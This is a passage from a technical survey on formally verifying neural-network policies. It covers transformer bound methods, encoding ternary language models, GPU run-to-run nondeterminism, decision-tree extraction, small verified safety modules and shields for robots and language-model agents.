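which is a valid upper limit for every α from 0 to 1. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, where the product is 0.18, α = 0 gives a limit of 0.9 and α = 1 gives 0.2. At q = 0.2 and k = 0.9, α = 0 is better. The best choice depends on the rest of the network, so the tool searches for the values of α that give the tightest bounds at the output. An earlier method always used α = 0.

They tested this on ten classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, with one to six layers. Each property allowed one word's vector to change. On the six-layer classifiers, the largest change they could verify was up to 3.6 times the largest verified with the earlier method. Judging by their stated dimensions, these classifiers have fewer than 10 million weights, excluding the word vectors, and they use a simplified normalisation without the square root. The method is sound for the real-number model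 but incomplete.

Marzari and colleagues list one transformer verifier in their overview of tools and mark it as not ready for reinforcement-learning policies. They also point out that most existing tools assume an input of fixed size, whereas a transformer policy may base its action on a history of any length.

### Stating what the policy must not do

Property φ3 of ACAS Xu consists of a few input ranges and four inequalities. The requirement "do not hit a person" cannot be written this way for a camera-driven robot, because nobody has a formula for the set of images that show a person. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that researchers usually approximate realistic inputs by small regions around training examples, which leaves out most of what a camera will see.

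Formal languages for describing behaviour over time, such as temporal logic, do not solve this problem. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates temporal logic with an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied. The formula is short, but it requires every state to be labelled with the robot's location and whether the room is occupied. In the paper's simulated building, the model supplies these labels. A real robot may need a second network to infer them from the camera image, and a mistake by that network could make the proof irrelevant.

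Some rules for language-model agents are easy to state precisely. For example, "Never delete a file outside this folder" is a condition on the agent's commands. A rule such as "Never mislead the user" is harder to formalise, because it would need a definition of misleading that covers any sentence the agent might write.

### Low-bit language models

Some language models are described as four-bit or ternary, meaning that their weights are stored in four bits each or as −1, 0 or +1. These descriptions apply only to the weights, and usually not to all of them, so a SAT solver cannot necessarily check such a model as it checks a binarised network.

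*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its ternary model with two 4-bit versions of another language model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. Both 4-bit versions keep their activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format, so an exact encoding of either would still need floating-point arithmetic throughout.

The 2-billion-parameter ternary model uses more integer arithmetic. Its linear layers compute weighted sums from ternary weights and 8-bit integer inputs, so the sums are exact regardless of the order in which terms are added, provided nothing overflows. Its average benchmark score is 54.2, close to the 55.2 of the original Qwen2.5 1.5B.

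The difficulty lies in the steps between the linear layers. *BitNet Distillation* (2025) gives the rule that converts a token's vector to integers. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each number x becomes

round(127·x/γ),

where γ is the largest absolute value in the vector. For the vector (0.5, −2, 1), γ is 2 and the integers are 32, −127 and 64. With weights +1, 0 and −1, the sum is 32 − 64 = −32. Multiplying by γ/127 converts this back to about −0.504, where exact arithmetic would give −0.5. In the PyTorch scheme described earlier, the scale is a constant. Here it depends on the input, so the formula has to find the largest number, divide by it in floating point and round, for every token at every linear layer.

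Other low-bit models keep some parts at higher precision. *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech recogniser with ternary weights in its language model. The first and last layers, which convert between tokens and vectors, use six-bit weights because they performed much worse with ternary ones. *BitNet Text Embeddings* (2026) makes only the linear weights inside the transformer layers ternary and adds extra normalisation steps to keep training stable. Lowering weight precision can therefore add more of the operations that are hardest to encode.

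Designers could replace more of the floating-point arithmetic. *BitNet v2* (2025) reports that reducing the activations of a 7-billion-parameter ternary model from eight bits to four lowered its average accuracy from 58.7% to 58.3%. The encoder would still have to handle softmax and normalisation, which designers could replace with integer approximations or lookup tables.

Even with integers throughout, the formula would be enormous. Ma and colleagues pack four ternary weights into a byte, and the model takes 0.4 gigabytes without its token vectors, which suggests about 1.6 billion ternary weights. If a third of them are zero, the rest need about 1.1 billion additions. Each 20-bit addition takes 280 clauses, so a single token would need roughly 300 billion, not counting attention. An 8-bit ACAS Xu network needs about 13 million clauses. The binarised traffic-sign classifiers in the verification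 competition have at most 1.8 million parameters, about a thousandth of the ternary model's count.

### Variation from run to run

An exact proof must also be about one definite program, and large models often do not run as one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models on the same questions in twelve configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors at a time, and three batch sizes (the number of questions processed together). The models always picked the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so with exact arithmetic each model would give identical answers in all twelve.

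The table shows how much accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, varied across the twelve configurations. The figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Model | bfloat16 | 16-bit (FP16) | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

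The cause is the order of additions. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so adding less than 1/256 (about 0.0039) to 1 has no effect. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is enough to raise 1 to the next number. Adding them to 1 in turn leaves it unchanged.

Such differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two runs then continued from different text. The first two models in the table write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so an early difference can grow over more tokens.

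Single precision greatly reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. On another set of mathematics problems, the first model's answers still varied in length by 139 tokens on average. Identical text does not prove that the calculations were identical, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds variation in the token probabilities as well.

A server can give different answers to the same request even if its hardware never changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an argument by He and Thinking Machines Lab that many GPU routines give the same result every time for a given batch size. But the server groups requests as they arrive, and a different batch size can change the order of additions. The answer to one request may therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

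One way to make a proof apply is to fix all of these details. Cordeiro and colleagues list several that the usual network files do not specify, including the order of operations, the choice of convolution method and the merging of layers at run time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents routines that fix some of them for linear layers. The routines convert 16-bit weights to single precision and add in an order that depends only on the dimensions of the problem, so different processors perform the same sequence of operations. A robot that runs its model on its own computer, one input at a time, also avoids the variation caused by batching. An agent that picks its tokens at random also needs either a fixed random seed or a proof that covers every token it might pick.

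The alternative is an error bound that covers every possible order of summation. This is hard at 16 bits, where Murray's certifier could not certify anything. If the hardware rounded every partial sum to bfloat16, the earlier bound for sums would no longer apply above 256 terms, and layers in language models are much wider than that. Processors often keep partial sums at higher precision, but manufacturers do not fully specify this arithmetic.

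### Extracting a smaller policy

An engineer can avoid verifying a large network by training a simpler policy to imitate it, then verifying and deploying the simpler policy. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method of this kind that produces decision trees. It runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in the states that the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on these examples. It gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. Bastani and his colleagues proved properties of trees that play a simplified version of the video game Pong and trees that balance a pole on a cart.

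A decision tree compares one input at a time with a stored threshold until it reaches a leaf, which contains an action, so each leaf covers a box of inputs. To check an open-loop property like φ3, a program only has to find the leaves whose boxes overlap the property's input range and check their actions. Comparing two floating-point numbers involves no rounding, so the result is bit-exact without any solver. The constant action in each box also simplifies closed-loop analysis, as it does for lookup-table controllers.

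The proof applies only to the tree, not to the original network, so the engineer has to deploy the tree and accept any loss of performance. Trees also need meaningful inputs, such as the position of the ball, because a threshold on one pixel gives little information. A camera-driven robot would need a separate network to extract these quantities, and the proof would not cover that network's mistakes.

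### A small verified module

Corsi and colleagues keep the large model but have a small network choose the robot's actions. In their system, FEARL, the large model reads the images and the instruction and outputs a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network, called the safety module, takes this vector and readings from simple sensors as input, and has two layers of 32 neurons. In one test, the large model was SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model, and the module received 16 context numbers and 11 distances from a laser scanner. A module of that size has about 2,000 weights.

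A typical property forbids moving forward when the scanner detects an obstacle close ahead. It must hold for every possible context vector. Hallucinations and run-to-run variation in the large model only change that vector, so they cannot make the module break the rule.

The safety module is small enough for the exact methods described earlier. An 8-bit version would need about 2 million clauses, by the same estimate as for ACAS Xu. Corsi and colleagues instead used ε-ProVe, which is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. It looks for boxes of inputs in which the module appears safe, and guarantees with a chosen probability that at most a small fraction ρ of their volume is unsafe. Marzari and colleagues compared ε-ProVe with an exact method for mapping the unsafe inputs of a vertical collision-avoidance network. The exact method took 6,352 seconds, while ε-ProVe found 90.5% of the unsafe region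 in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

Outside the certified boxes, a second program checks each action as the robot runs and replaces it if it is unsafe. Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations on three simulated tasks, with few replacements and a small loss of performance. The indoor navigation policy also worked on a physical robot without further training.

Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It limits the share of time steps with a violation to

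ρ × D × V,

where V is the certified share of the input space and D measures how strongly the robot's inputs concentrate in one part of that space. If all inputs were equally common, D would be 1, and ρ = 0.001 with V = 0.9 would allow fewer than one violation in 1,000 steps. But real inputs are not spread evenly. If each of the 27 inputs in the SmolVLA test stayed in one half of its range, D would be at least 2^27, or about 134 million. The formula would then give a limit far above 100%, which is no guarantee at all. An exact proof for the module would avoid this problem.

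Either kind of proof covers only what the simple sensors measure. The scanner may miss a glass door, and its distance readings do not show whether the robot is carrying the wrong medicine. The property is also open-loop, so proving it does not rule out collisions.

### Shields

The program that replaces unsafe actions in FEARL is a shield. A shield can also work alone, between any policy and the machine. In the earlier braking example, the car may accelerate only if the gap is more than 25.4 metres. If the policy outputs "accelerate" at 20 metres, the shield brakes instead. A shield that enforces such a control envelope gives the unlimited-time guarantee of Teuber and colleagues without a proof about the network, so the guarantee holds regardless of the policy's size, number format or run-to-run variation.

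The guarantee still depends on the sensors, the plant model and the shield's own code, including its rounding. The shield must also have a safe action available at all times, so the rule applies while there is still room to brake. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this kind of shielding mainly in small, discrete problems.

Corsi and colleagues point out two practical drawbacks. Checking every action takes time, especially when the shield has to search for a safe replacement among continuous commands. The replacement may also be a poor choice for the task. For example, a robot that constantly brakes is safe but can't do its job. Verifying a small module in advance shows where the shield can stay inactive, although how often it has to act still depends on the situations the robot meets.

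For a language-model agent, the shield could be an ordinary program that allows file deletion only in a listed folder. The program is short enough to verify with standard software tools, and its guarantee holds for any model and any prompt, as long as the agent has no other way to delete files. The shield does not prevent the agent from deleting the wrong file inside that folder.
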